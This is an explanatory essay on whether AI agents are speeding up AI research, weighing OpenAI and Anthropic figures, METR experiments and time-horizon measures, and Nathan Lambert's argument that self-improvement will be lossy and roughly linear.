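In September, OpenAI warned that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Choosing what to work on is one of the slow steps. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining researchers had developed ideas for the later model with an agent, and one said the agent had supplied key insights.

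Checking agents' work is another slow step. Agents have cut the time it takes to try out an experimental tool from several days to one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to find and correct, so some of the time saved goes into supervision.

A bottleneck that shifts from one step to another limits each round of improvement but doesn't necessarily end growth. It also gives developers a reason to work on the slow step next. Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on whether they can automate each new bottleneck before it cancels the gain from automating the last one.

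### Lossy self-improvement

Earlier in 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, that obstacles like these would prevent an explosion. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He gives three reasons. AI is good at optimising one number at a time, while the best researchers balance many goals. Additional agents tend to repeat each other's work, and people can supervise only a limited number of them. People will also decide who gets the chips, however good the models become.

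An experiment by METR supports the first point. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from an already heavily optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR also calculated the budget at which a model and a person would achieve equal gains, and the results ranged from zero to $3,300. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The six models were older than those Anthropic and OpenAI were using by October.

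Researchers' behaviour suggests that the second limit is looser than Lambert expected. He thought working with three or four agents was a large gain but that few people could make use of 30 or 40. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16. These figures don't measure how much the extra agents help.

The claim that progress will look linear is harder to test because the answer depends on the units. The capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year, in nearly a straight line. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. By that rule, a linear rise of 14 points a year on the index means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

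Even on the index, Anthropic's progress sped up when Lambert's obstacles should have been slowing it. This is evidence against his view if AI caused the speedup and will keep adding to it. But he also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, and if progress now continues at the new rate without speeding up further, the result will be much as he described, only faster.

### Tests that run out before abilities do

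A flat test score may mean only that the questions have become too easy. A percentage score cannot exceed 100. A model that improves from 90 to 99 per cent makes a tenth as many mistakes but gains only nine points, and any further improvement can add at most one more.

METR designed the time horizon to get around this problem. It combines three sets of tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The scale has no upper end, but METR still needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. With a range that wide, an apparent acceleration could be a statistical accident.

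Percentage scores can suggest a ceiling where there is none, but time horizons can mislead in the other direction. Ord noted that a time horizon could become infinite even if general ability did not, so the measure can suggest an explosion that isn't happening.

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, and they contain the best evidence of slower progress. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because a specialist works faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times its test uses. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents could complete at this success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

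Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that an agent which passes a day-long test can do a day's research. They are weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the record covers only a few months, researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved, and the success rate on longer tasks was still rising.

### Looking for the bend

METR looked for shortages of ideas, computing and data that could stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Even if METR is right, a year without a bottleneck is weak evidence of how far away the ceiling is, since early growth looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far. The measurements also don't determine whether returns to research will stay high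 enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Combining companies' revenue can also make growth appear to accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total increased the overall growth rate, even if neither company's own growth sped up.

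Some people who expected little acceleration in 2026 seem to have guessed too low. METR's staff had thought a marked speed-up at Anthropic would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's best estimate is now about 2 times, though it still considers 1.3 plausible.

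Like Pearl's population ceiling, the two low guesses about one year are a reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for a slowdown, though they are not evidence that progress will never slow. Diminishing returns may well be at work already, and METR's staff were right to look for them, but nobody could tell from their existence alone when they would outweigh the help that AI gives to its own development.
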